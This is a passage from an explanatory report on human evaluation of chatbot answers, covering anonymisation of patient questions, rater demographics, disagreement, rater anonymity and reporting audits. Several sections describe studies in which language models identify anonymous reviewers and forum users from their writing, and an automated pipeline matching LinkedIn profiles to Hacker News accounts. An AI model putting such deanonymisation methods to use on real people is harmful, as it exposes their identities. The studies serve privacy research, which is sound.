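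The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines in July 2026 that follow the ruling. The same dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A paper that states only that "the data were anonymised" therefore doesn't specify who would be unable to identify the people in the data.

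The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The negotiating position that member states agreed in October 2026 would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Member states still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament.

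### Recognising the writer

Even a text without quasi-identifiers shows something of how its author writes and thinks. Desai and colleagues, whose experiments on recognising AI models were described earlier, also tested whether models could recognise people. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 people. The models saw one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55.5 per cent of the reviews.

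Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the reviewer. The team asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. It had identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76 per cent of those by people it rated 3. The pattern was similar for recent comments on Reddit, a discussion site. Fable 5.2 found the username behind 69 per cent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by people with none.

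Most of the clinic's patients have probably published little, so they are less exposed to this kind of recognition than academics. Doctors who write answers for comparison with a chatbot's may be more exposed. Obscurity may also become less protective. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 identified about 8 per cent of comments from Reddit accounts that it rated as unfamiliar, and none at lower settings.

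Identifying someone is easier with a list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 per cent. Someone with the clinic's appointment list for 14 May would have far fewer names to consider.

Comparing a text with what the same person has posted elsewhere can also identify the writer. Lermen and colleagues automated this with language models. They searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. One model summarised what each person had revealed about their life and work. Software then found the 100 most similar forum accounts for each profile, a second model picked the most likely one, and a third checked the match and gave a confidence rating.

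When the researchers accepted only the system's most confident matches, so that 99 per cent of those accepted were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method that compared fixed categories, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent. The people in this test were probably easier to identify than average, because they had all linked their two accounts publicly. The researchers removed the links and names for the experiment.

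The amount of text also matters, because a single question to the clinic reveals much less than months of conversation with a chatbot. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others, using only what they had written about films. With the threshold at 90 per cent, the system matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

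Lermen and colleagues' closest test to a chatbot evaluation used interviews that an AI system had conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts. The team gave an AI agent with web search the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11 of them, and 9 of the names appeared to be right when the team checked by hand, though they could not be certain. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their research, but the agent needed no list of names, and in a similar test on forum users each search cost between one and four dollars.

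### Testing the protection

A team can test its anonymisation by asking people to play a "motivated intruder", someone who has no special access but tries to find out who a text is about. *Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022) applied this test to a free program that replaces names, places, dates and other details with labels such as "location 1". For the test, 401 people wrote short descriptions of celebrities, lesser-known people with Wikipedia pages and invented people. After the program had processed the descriptions, another 366 people tried to identify the subjects.

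The intruders identified 18 per cent of the celebrities, 2 per cent of the lesser-known people and 1 per cent of the invented people. They could identify an invented person only if the program had missed the name. In a second study, with 20 celebrities, intruders identified 26 per cent. Intruders often combined small clues that the program had left in. One recognised the actor Daniel Craig from a remark that a film would be his last in a series. Another recognised Kate Middleton from mentions of an illness during pregnancy and a well-known sister.

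Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the low rates are the realistic ones for research, because the public does not know such details about ordinary people. This is reasonable if the intruder is a stranger. But Maria's colleagues know as much about her as the public knows about Kate Middleton, and one of them might be a rater.

The result also depends on the intruder's abilities. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, gave the 1,080 descriptions from the second study to GPT-3.5, then a leading model. It identified the person in 72.6 per cent of them, compared with 26.4 per cent for the human intruders. The model had two advantages that would not help it to identify Maria. Its instructions were to name a celebrity, which narrowed the possibilities considerably, and its training data presumably included a great deal about all 20 celebrities.

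Patsakis and Lykousas then had GPT-3.5 anonymise the original descriptions. For example, it replaced "15 Grammy awards" with "multiple awards" and rewrote the surrounding sentences. This helped only a little. When allowed two guesses, the model identified 68.3 per cent of the people from its own versions, compared with 79.7 per cent from Textwash's.

Giving the anonymiser feedback can improve it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to infer personal attributes from a comment, such as the writer's age or location, and a second to rewrite the text that revealed them, repeating this for several rounds. One of its examples shows why removing stated facts is not enough. A writer mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. Deleting only "25" does not hide the writer's age, because a reader can still work it out from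 the iPhone's release date.

Three rounds of anonymisation reduced the accuracy of the guesses from 66.3 to 45.3 per cent. Accuracy was unlikely to reach zero, because anyone can guess a writer's sex correctly about half the time. The test measures how accurately personal details can be guessed, whereas an intruder test measures whether people can be identified. Correctly guessing that a writer is 52 could help identify her, but would not be enough on its own.

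Rewriting is a weaker defence when the author is already familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rephrase texts to disguise their authors' style. On a set of private peer reviews, the two models they tested named the right author about 41 per cent of the time before rewriting and about 15 per cent after. But on 34 stories by authors very familiar to Claude Opus 5.5, that model named the right author for 32 before rewriting and still did so for about 28 after. The subject of a text, as well as its style, can identify its author.

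### What raters lose

Anonymising a text can also remove its meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* compared several anonymisation methods on Reddit-style posts, using a language model to guess eight personal attributes from each version. The table gives some of its results. Meaning and readability are scored from 0 to 1, and the original text scores 1.

| Method | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept | Readability |
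|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 41.1% | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Rewriting with feedback (Staab and colleagues) | 36.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting that considers the writer's purpose | 35.3% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The paper's own method, in the last row, first works out why someone is writing, then tries to keep the details that serve that purpose and remove or blur the rest. On these posts it kept more of the meaning without weakening privacy. On a second set of invented comments it protected privacy less well than Staab and colleagues' method, as the model guessed 41.0 per cent of attributes correctly, compared with 33.4 per cent after theirs. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between attributes. In the first set, correct guesses about location fell from 59 to 10 per cent, but those about income did not fall.

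The clinic could apply the same idea to Maria's question. Her diabetes has to stay, because the question is about her tablets. Her job seems irrelevant, but patients must not drive for a while after sedation, and a good answer might tell her to cancel her lessons. "I drive for a living" would keep that fact while describing more people. If 1 person in 30 drives for a living, the expected numbers of other matches in the city are:

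| Details left in the question | Other people who match |
|---|---|
| Driving instructor, 52, diabetes | 0.6 |
| Drives for a living, 52, diabetes | 10 |
| Driving instructor, 52 | 12 |
| 52, diabetes | 300 |

Deleting the job protects the person much more than deleting the illness does, and it does less damage to the question. Describing the job more vaguely is a compromise. A program that masks every detail of a certain type cannot make such choices, so someone who understands the medicine has to be involved.

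The effect on the ratings depends on when the clinic anonymises the questions. Suppose the chatbots receive Maria's full question but the nurses see a version without her job. Chatbot A's advice to cancel her driving lessons will then look made up, while chatbot B's general advice will look fine, so the nurses might mark A down for tailoring its advice to her. A's answer would also reveal the job that the staff had removed, so the staff would have to edit the answers too.

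If the clinic anonymises the questions first, the chatbots and the nurses see the same text, and the comparison is fair. But the questions are then vaguer, so a chatbot that is good at using personal details has fewer chances to show it. Missing details might also make the nurses disagree more, as HealthBench's physicians tended to when a conversation lacked context, so the clinic should test the anonymised questions in a pilot.

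Figures suggesting that anonymisation removes little useful information may come from much easier tasks than those raters face. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.8 per cent accuracy before anonymisation and 92.0 per cent afterwards. A reader can tell that a reviewer hated a film without knowing who directed it, but a nurse often needs to know a patient's age to judge a dose.

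### Protections that do not depend on anonymity

Raters sometimes see identifying details that nobody has removed. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and photographs. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it. Users can tell a chatbot anything, so a company that has raters read real conversations should expect its filters to miss some identifying details.

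Other protections can reduce the harm when this happens. The most basic is to ask for consent and explain who will read the material. Maria might agree to three nurses at her own clinic but not to hundreds of people on an online platform. However, she cannot consent for a relative she mentions. Patients who agree may also differ from those who refuse. If people with embarrassing symptoms tend to refuse, the evaluation will provide little evidence of how well the chatbots answer them.

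A second protection is to limit who has access. Desai and colleagues describe unusually detailed arrangements for the ICML reviews. Only the former programme chair opened the reviews, with approval from a university ethics board. The companies whose models he tested received the text of each review but no names, email addresses or codes, under terms that barred them from training on it. The paper reports only totals and quotes no reviews.

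Leaving out names would not have been enough to protect the reviewers in the experiment, because one company's model could name more than half of them from the text. The restricted access and the contracts protected them. A clinic that uses a language model to rate answers or anonymise questions also needs such protections, because it may be sending patients' words to another company. Textwash avoids this problem by running entirely on the user's computer.

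Confidentiality terms can forbid raters to copy what they read, discuss it or try to identify anyone. These terms suit the clinic's nurses, who already have a professional duty of confidentiality and could lose their jobs for breaching it. They are harder to enforce among temporary workers in several countries. A nurse may still recognise a neighbour, so the clinic should let nurses skip any question whose writer they think they know.

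The clinic could also avoid using patients' words by having specialists write the questions, as Babun and Oluş did, or by having a language model generate synthetic ones. One of the two datasets in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* consists entirely of invented comments with invented authors. But invented questions may be clearer and more alike than real ones. Maria might forget to mention her diabetes, but an anaesthesiologist writing the question for her would probably include it. If a model bases its questions on real ones, staff need to check that it has not copied identifying details.

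Publishing the questions carries more risk than showing them to raters. The clinic can revoke a nurse's access but cannot withdraw a file that strangers have downloaded, and future models may identify people whom current models cannot. But keeping the questions private prevents other researchers from checking the nurses' ratings. The clinic could publish synthetic examples and let outside researchers read the real questions on its own computers, under the same confidentiality terms as the nurses.

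## Does it matter who the raters are, and can they stay anonymous?

Raters may need anonymity. But if their backgrounds or beliefs affect their judgements, readers need to know something about them to interpret the results. Beliefs can make a large difference to ratings on contested subjects. The evidence that age, gender and race affect ratings is weaker, and these traits usually predict an individual's ratings poorly.

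### Beliefs and backgrounds

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, and the table shows how their answers correlated with their racism ratings of the five prejudiced posts.

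| Rater's belief or outlook | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The last correlation means that scores on one scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Race mattered less, with Black raters scoring the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white raters 3.59, and no significant difference between the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were. Sap and colleagues asked for people's own opinions (descriptive annotation), so detailed guidelines might have reduced the differences.

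Raters can also differ when the questions are more specific. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people judged conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the team removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 Americans remained. Each had judged all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about particular dangers, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

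Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one of these conversations. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. A panel drawn only from those White raters would probably not have flagged it.

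In a larger collection of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, however, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone after adjusting for other traits, though some combinations of race and gender did have an effect. East Asian women, for example, were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe. The collection included only 24 Asian raters in total, so a few unusual individuals could have produced that result.

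### What demographics leave unexplained

A reanalysis of another well-known study shows how easily the scores of a few people can be mistaken for the view of a group. In the original study, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. After adjustment for other traits, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and White raters scored them 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

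Each person had rated about 50 comments, but the statistical model did not allow for some people being generally harsher than others. Such a model treats 50 high scores from one easily offended 62-year-old as if they came from 50 different people in their sixties. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, ran a similar model with and without an allowance for each rater's general harshness. Every significant demographic effect disappeared when the allowance was included.

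The estimates hardly changed. The gap between Black and Asian raters was 0.18 points in one model and 0.19 in the other, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. With the larger standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference between the groups and one large enough to matter.

Maurer and colleagues then analysed four collections of ratings of harmful language, with more than 8,000 raters in total. Demographic traits mattered mainly in combination with other factors, such as the text's wording or the rater's politics. In Pei and Jurgens's data, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while among liberals the pattern was reversed. These findings may not carry over to new raters, because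 when the team split the raters of one collection into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Demographics also explained little in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts to AI systems from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3 per cent. The team points out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much the raters' traits could explain. A trait that matters little on average can also matter a great deal for a few items, as race did for the lynching conversation.

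Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn to predict a person's ratings from their age, gender, race and education. For people who were not in the training data, adding these details to the text barely improved the model's predictions. The model was Llama 3 8B, which is small and dated, and a stronger one might learn more. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found demographics useful for prediction.

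All of these studies concern offence or harm, where people's values differ. On a more technical task, a rater's background may matter mainly because of the expertise it brings. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), 603 people rated the quality of charts and other visualisations. Ratings from people with relevant jobs or higher degrees were somewhat closer to the expert standard, but every group made the same kinds of errors.

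The clinic should not assume, then, that an older and a younger nurse will have different views. It would learn more by asking nurses about things directly relevant to the task, such as whether they already use chatbot A or think patients should hear about rare complications.

### Ten raters and one answer

Suppose the clinic asks ten patients whether a chatbot's answers are safe to send. One answer tells a man who uses insulin to have only water from midnight before his colonoscopy, but does not mention adjusting his dose. Seven raters call it safe. The other three, the only raters who use insulin, object that his blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The clinic could combine the ten judgements in several ways.

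| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe |
| Average (safe = 1, unsafe = 0) | 0.7 |
| Discussion | Unsafe, if the three explain the danger and the others accept it |
| Adjudicator | Unsafe, if the adjudicator understands diabetes |
| Whole distribution | 7 safe, 3 unsafe, with all three insulin users objecting |

The majority is wrong here because most of the raters lack the relevant knowledge. The average shows how many raters disagreed but not why, and 0.7 could also mean that three raters carelessly clicked the wrong button. Discussion lets raters share what they know, though they may instead defer to someone who is confident or senior.

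In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled each item independently and discussed their differences, and a third, the adjudicator, decided any that remained. This produces a clear verdict, but the adjudicator's background then matters more than anyone else's.

Using experts instead of a crowd can change many verdicts. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority view of their diverse raters with labels from in-house safety experts, and the two differed on 34 per cent of the conversations. On 30 per cent of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts may have recognised dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter company policy, since they also wrote rater guidelines.

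The clinic should check that the split between insulin users and other raters is not a coincidence. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so three random objections would come from exactly these three people once in 120 times. That is fairly strong evidence of a real difference if the clinic chose the answer in advance. But if it searched 100 answers with three objections each, it would expect about one such split by luck. The raters' reasons, or the same split on several answers about insulin, would be better evidence.

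The panel also had to include the right people. If 1 person in 50 uses insulin, a random panel of ten has an 82 per cent chance of including nobody who does. All ten might then call the answer safe, and their perfect agreement would hide the problem. When a question concerns a small group, the clinic should recruit extra raters from that group.

### A single label or the whole distribution

The strongest argument for a single label is that someone has to act. The clinic must either send the answer or withhold it, and to compare two chatbots it needs to reduce hundreds of judgements to something simpler. Some disagreement is only carelessness, and combining ratings can cancel out individual mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere differences of belief from errors. Collecting many ratings for every item is also expensive, as Maurer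 and colleagues concede.

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that each item has one correct label. Homan and colleagues describe Aroyo and Welty's approach as treating a rating as the joint product of the rater, the content and the question, so disagreement is not always the rater's fault. Fleisig and colleagues question the same assumption in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), and Mei and colleagues cite them as advocates of reporting disagreements in more detail. Sap and colleagues call majority votes inadequate for judging toxic language because the result depends on whose views are in the majority.

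Their findings show why keeping every rating is not a complete solution. The distribution for a prejudiced post includes low ratings from people with racist beliefs. A company that moderates comments may not want to give those ratings equal weight, but it cannot tell from the distribution whose ratings to discount. In the insulin example, medical facts can settle who is right. If the answer had instead blamed the man's diabetes on laziness and the three had found it insulting, no specialist could prove them right or wrong, but they would still be better placed than the other seven to say how such a patient might take it.

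The clinic can keep all the ratings and still make one decision, provided it states the rule for combining them. It might withhold an answer about insulin if any of the three insulin users objects, or only if at least two do. Suppose each of them independently objects to 80 per cent of dangerous answers and 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous answers withheld | Safe answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
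| One objection is enough | 99% | 27% |
| At least two must object | 90% | 3% |
| All three must object | 51% | 0.1% |

The right rule depends on how much worse it is to send a dangerous answer than to withhold a safe one. If staff check every withheld answer, the main drawback of the first rule is the staff time it takes. If the clinic keeps the individual ratings, it can change its rule later, and readers can see which answers a different rule would have withheld.

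### What anonymity protects and hides

Anonymity can protect raters from exposure and pressure. Sap and colleagues asked participants about their politics and racial attitudes, and the answers could harm participants if an employer or neighbour found out. A nurse at the clinic may hesitate to criticise chatbot A if the manager who bought it will see her scores. A junior doctor may not want to contradict a consultant in public.

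But complete anonymity would also prevent readers from learning that a rater owns shares in chatbot A's maker or helped develop the chatbot. Readers could not tell whether all three nurses had trained under the same consultant, in which case their agreement would be less impressive. And without a record of identity, one person could take part twice and look like two independent raters.

Raters sometimes take part more than once. In the first two rounds of Homan and colleagues' data, 96 people each rated some or all of the same 990 conversations. Thirteen people took part in both rounds, so the second was not a completely independent check on the first. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) drew attention to the related problem of online workers who are no longer new to the kind of study they are taking part in. Maurer and colleagues found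 rater codes with conflicting personal details and excluded them because one code might stand for several people or for someone answering at random.

### When a description or a code identifies someone

A small expert panel is hard to describe without identifying its members. Suppose a paper describes Rater 2 as a gastroenterologist with 27 years of practice at a named hospital. If the hospital has 12 gastroenterologists and its website gives the year each one qualified, a reader could probably identify Rater 2 in a few minutes and link that person to any scores the paper lists for Rater 2. Giving only a range, such as "8 to 27 years", still points to the least and most experienced members.

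Descriptions of larger panels can have the same problem. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) breaks down its 21 raters by native language, and only one is listed as German-Italian. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their 12 raters, some of them co-authors, as two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. A reader could make a good guess at who some of them are from the author list. There was little reason to hide the raters in either study, but the same details could identify people who had been promised anonymity.

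Several harmless details can also combine to identify a rater, as they can for patients. Two genders, five racial groups and three age groups make 30 combinations, so the 104 raters in *DICES Dataset* average fewer than four per combination. A colleague who knew which people took part might be able to pick out one person's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model. For raters in its training data, personal details improved predictions mainly when no other rater shared the same combination, which suggests that the details were standing in for a name.

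Unanimous results can also reveal individual votes. If the clinic reports that all three insulin users objected, anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of them also knows how the neighbour voted. Reporting results by group shows the minority's objection, but it makes the group's members easier to expose.

Online platforms usually identify workers by codes, but *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) showed that these codes can be used to identify a person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, researchers and workers knew one another only by a 14-character code, which encouraged people to expect privacy, according to UT iSchool's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*. However, Amazon used the same code for the worker elsewhere on its site, including on product reviews (Robinson, 2016, *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs*). In one demonstration,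 a web search for a code turned up the worker's full name and photograph.

When announcing the finding, Lease warned that workers may have posted such information without realising that anyone could link it to their code. If a researcher published the codes beside answers about illness or racial attitudes, readers could link those answers to named people. Not every worker was exposed. *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, a later guide for researchers, reports that a search for its writer's own code found nothing. It is unclear whether Amazon still builds the codes in the same way, but researchers have little reason to publish them.

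### Workable compromises

Researchers can describe the panel as a group and leave out individual profiles. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) has a field where a team can summarise its raters' gender, race and age. Most people seem willing to supply this information. More than 95 per cent of Pei and Jurgens's participants completed a background questionnaire, which explained why the team was asking and let them decline to answer.

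Merging small groups protects their members but can make the results hard to interpret. To preserve anonymity, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "other" category with three people who had chosen "other" or declined to state their race. This group's odds of rating a conversation as anything other than safe were about 2.6 times those of White raters. The result doesn't show how any particular community would rate the conversations, because the seven people had little in common except belonging to small categories.

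A team can detect repeat participation by giving each person a random code that stays the same across every round of the study. One staff member who does not analyse the ratings can hold the list that links codes to names. This is pseudonymisation, so the team should protect the list and delete it when it is no longer needed. The team should not calculate the new codes from the platform's codes with a known formula, because anyone who has a worker's original code could repeat the calculation.

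Individual ratings are more useful to other researchers than averages, but they do not have to be public. Sap and colleagues ask people to contact them for the anonymised data. A team that gives access this way can set conditions, such as a ban on trying to identify raters, and can release the most sensitive answers only to those who need them.

Readers cannot judge conflicts of interest from a summary of age and gender. Each rater can declare any payment, shares, friendships or development work that connects them to the systems being tested, and the paper can report these declarations for the panel as a whole. For the clinic, it might state that none of the three nurses has a financial link to either company, that one uses chatbot A every week, and that all three report to the manager who bought it. Someone outside the project, such as a member of the hospital's ethics committee, could check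 the names and declarations without publishing them. If a conflict is serious, the clinic should replace the nurse, because disclosure would not remove its influence on her scores.

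## How often are the safeguards used, and do the results repeat?

Many researchers do not report whether raters had guidelines, how often the raters agreed or whether they knew the source of an output. This makes it hard to count how often researchers use the safeguards, and harder to repeat their work. When teams have repeated an evaluation under closely matched conditions, some results held and others reversed.

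### What papers report

Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. In each paper, people had judged long model outputs such as summaries, stories or dialogues. The team checked every paper for 20 details that another researcher would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. About half of the papers included the rater guidelines, 46 per cent gave an agreement figure, and 22 per cent described a procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training or a pilot.

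The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, and none reported them all. Some details don't apply to every study, but the team expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The count was lenient, because a paper earned credit for any information about a detail. Keeping only the samples on which all raters agreed counted as a form of quality control. This guarantees high agreement in the remaining data but may remove the difficult cases.

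Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period and a wider range of work, including dataset labelling. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so a paper can contain several. The papers stated where the raters came from for 90.4 per cent of tasks and how expert they were for 86.5 per cent. They reported rater training for only 18.7 per cent and released guidelines for 34.1 per cent. These rates may be too high for the whole field, because the team searched for papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract.

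Throughout the period, studies that evaluated models reported less than studies that built datasets. They more often left out how they recruited, paid and trained their raters. This may be because people who use a dataset want to know how it was made, while an evaluation is often a few paragraphs near the end of a paper about something else. Mei and colleagues also found no obvious improvement in reporting when researchers used human ratings to check LLM judges.

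The audits' figures for guidelines differ partly because the teams counted different things. Ruan and colleagues, who found defects in most of the guidelines they checked, counted papers from 2020 to 2022 that had released their guidelines (30 per cent). Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for a separate document, an appendix or a link (34 per cent of tasks), while Mei and colleagues accepted any information about the guidelines (about half of papers). The papers Mei and colleagues audited are also newer, so some of the difference may be real progress.

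### How well did the auditors agree?

The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues also shows how hard it is to follow guidelines consistently. To check Gemini's work, 12 researchers extracted the same details by hand from 41 papers. They had written definitions, examples and coding rules, and had held pilots and long group discussions. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 79.2 per cent of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585.

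That is below even the lower of Krippendorff's thresholds, 0.67. The researchers' task also sounds much easier than judging a chatbot's advice, since they only had to record what a paper said about its raters. The table shows how widely agreement varied between questions.

| What the researchers recorded | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper gave raters' ages | 98.6% | 0.95 |
| How specifically it reported pay | 95.8% | 0.91 |
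| Whether raters had training | 83.1% | 0.63 |
| Where raters came from | 66.2% | 0.52 |
| Whether the guidelines were available | 66.2% | 0.33 |
| Whether the team filtered the ratings afterwards | 66.2% | 0.19 |

The last three rows have the same percentage agreement but very different alphas, partly because the question about where raters came from had five answers and the other two had only two. Rare answers also lowered the average alpha. Few papers gave raters' country of origin, and alpha for that question was slightly negative despite 88.7 per cent agreement, but leaving that question out would raise the average only to 0.61.

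Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague papers. That is plausible, but their rules also required judgement. Researchers could mark guidelines as available only if someone "could realistically repeat the annotation" with them, and two careful readers may disagree about that. The instructions for Gemini were looser and let it accept a link to guidelines even if the link might be broken. The 34.1 per cent figure may therefore be higher than human readers would have found.

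Gemini's answers matched those the researchers finally agreed on with an alpha of 0.606. The researchers consider this good enough for describing trends across many papers, but not for judging individual papers.

Similarly, three less experienced members of Mei and colleagues' team trained for three weeks and then agreed with the two leaders on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51). The paper later offers a model paragraph to show other researchers how to report such details, but gives the agreement there as 73 per cent and kappa as 0.54. The discrepancy is too small to affect the audit's conclusions, but it shows that even a paper about reporting these figures can easily get them wrong.

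### Blinding in medical studies

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' scheme has no category for whether raters knew the source of an output, so reviews of medical research provide better evidence about blinding. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 41 (29 per cent) reported blinded raters, 20 (14 per cent) had unblinded raters, and 80 (56 per cent) gave no information about blinding. These counts total 141, so one study is unaccounted for.

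Of the 61 studies that reported whether raters were blinded, 67 per cent used blinding. The rate is probably lower among the other studies, because researchers who blind their raters have good reason to mention it. If none of those other studies used blinding, the overall rate would be 29 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 85 per cent, so we can't conclude that most medical researchers let raters see the source. Blinding also matters less when a team scores one chatbot's answers without comparing them with anything else, because there is only one source to hide.

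Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, reviewed 24 studies. Six reported full blinding and four reported partial blinding. The review put the other 14 in a single category for studies that either did not report blinding or did not use it, so its counts don't show how many studies stated that their raters knew the source. AQAT:RoB, the tool for judging the risk of bias, lets users rate such gaps in reporting as "unclear".

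The diabetes studies also reported agreement inconsistently. Ten gave a statistic, five described a process such as a consensus discussion, and nine gave neither. Only three involved patients or members of the public, although all the materials were meant for them.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) is a broader review, covering 71 studies published up to July 2025. Of these, 47 used at most five raters, including 22 that used only one or two. Many researchers wrote their own rubrics and used the same words in different ways. "Usefulness", for example, could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Five studies did not define their criteria. The limitation researchers acknowledged most often was their raters' subjectivity.

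Studies can use safeguards without reporting them, and the safeguards they do report can fail. A review of this kind would count the German drug information study as blinded, although its raters recognised almost every answer from ChatGPT.

### Have checklists changed practice?

The papers in both language-processing audits came from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2022, the ACL introduced a Responsible NLP (natural language processing) Checklist, which asks researchers to consider their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared reporting before and after its introduction.

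| Share of tasks for which papers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Available guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Rater training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether raters were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Number of raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Filtering of ratings afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |

Most of these rates rose. Filtering may have become less common because researchers relied less on crowdworkers, who did 46.7 per cent of the tasks in the earlier period and 25.0 per cent in the later one.

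However, reporting was already improving before the checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported, then extended the 2018–2021 trend to estimate what would have happened without a checklist. The average score rose modestly in 2022 but then grew more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

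The checklist may have helped even though improvement slowed. The earlier trend covers only four years, and the easiest improvements may have come first. Some researchers may also have changed their habits in 2021, when the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced the checklist that ACL used as a model for its own. After 2022, reporting at the three largest conferences in the data became more similar, so the checklist may have helped to set a common standard. Model evaluations, which have poorer reporting, became more common, but this explains only part of the slowdown, because scores for studies that built datasets also levelled off.

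The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is more specific. Shimorina and Belz introduced it in 2021 as a template for recording the details of a human evaluation, and Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. If the clinic published a completed datasheet with its results, another hospital would not have to ask how the nurses trained or what they saw on screen. Neither of the language-processing audits measured whether teams that use HEDS report more or get more repeatable results.

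Mei and colleagues point out that researchers fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. A datasheet has the same weakness unless someone checks it against the guidelines and the data.

### Repeating earlier evaluations

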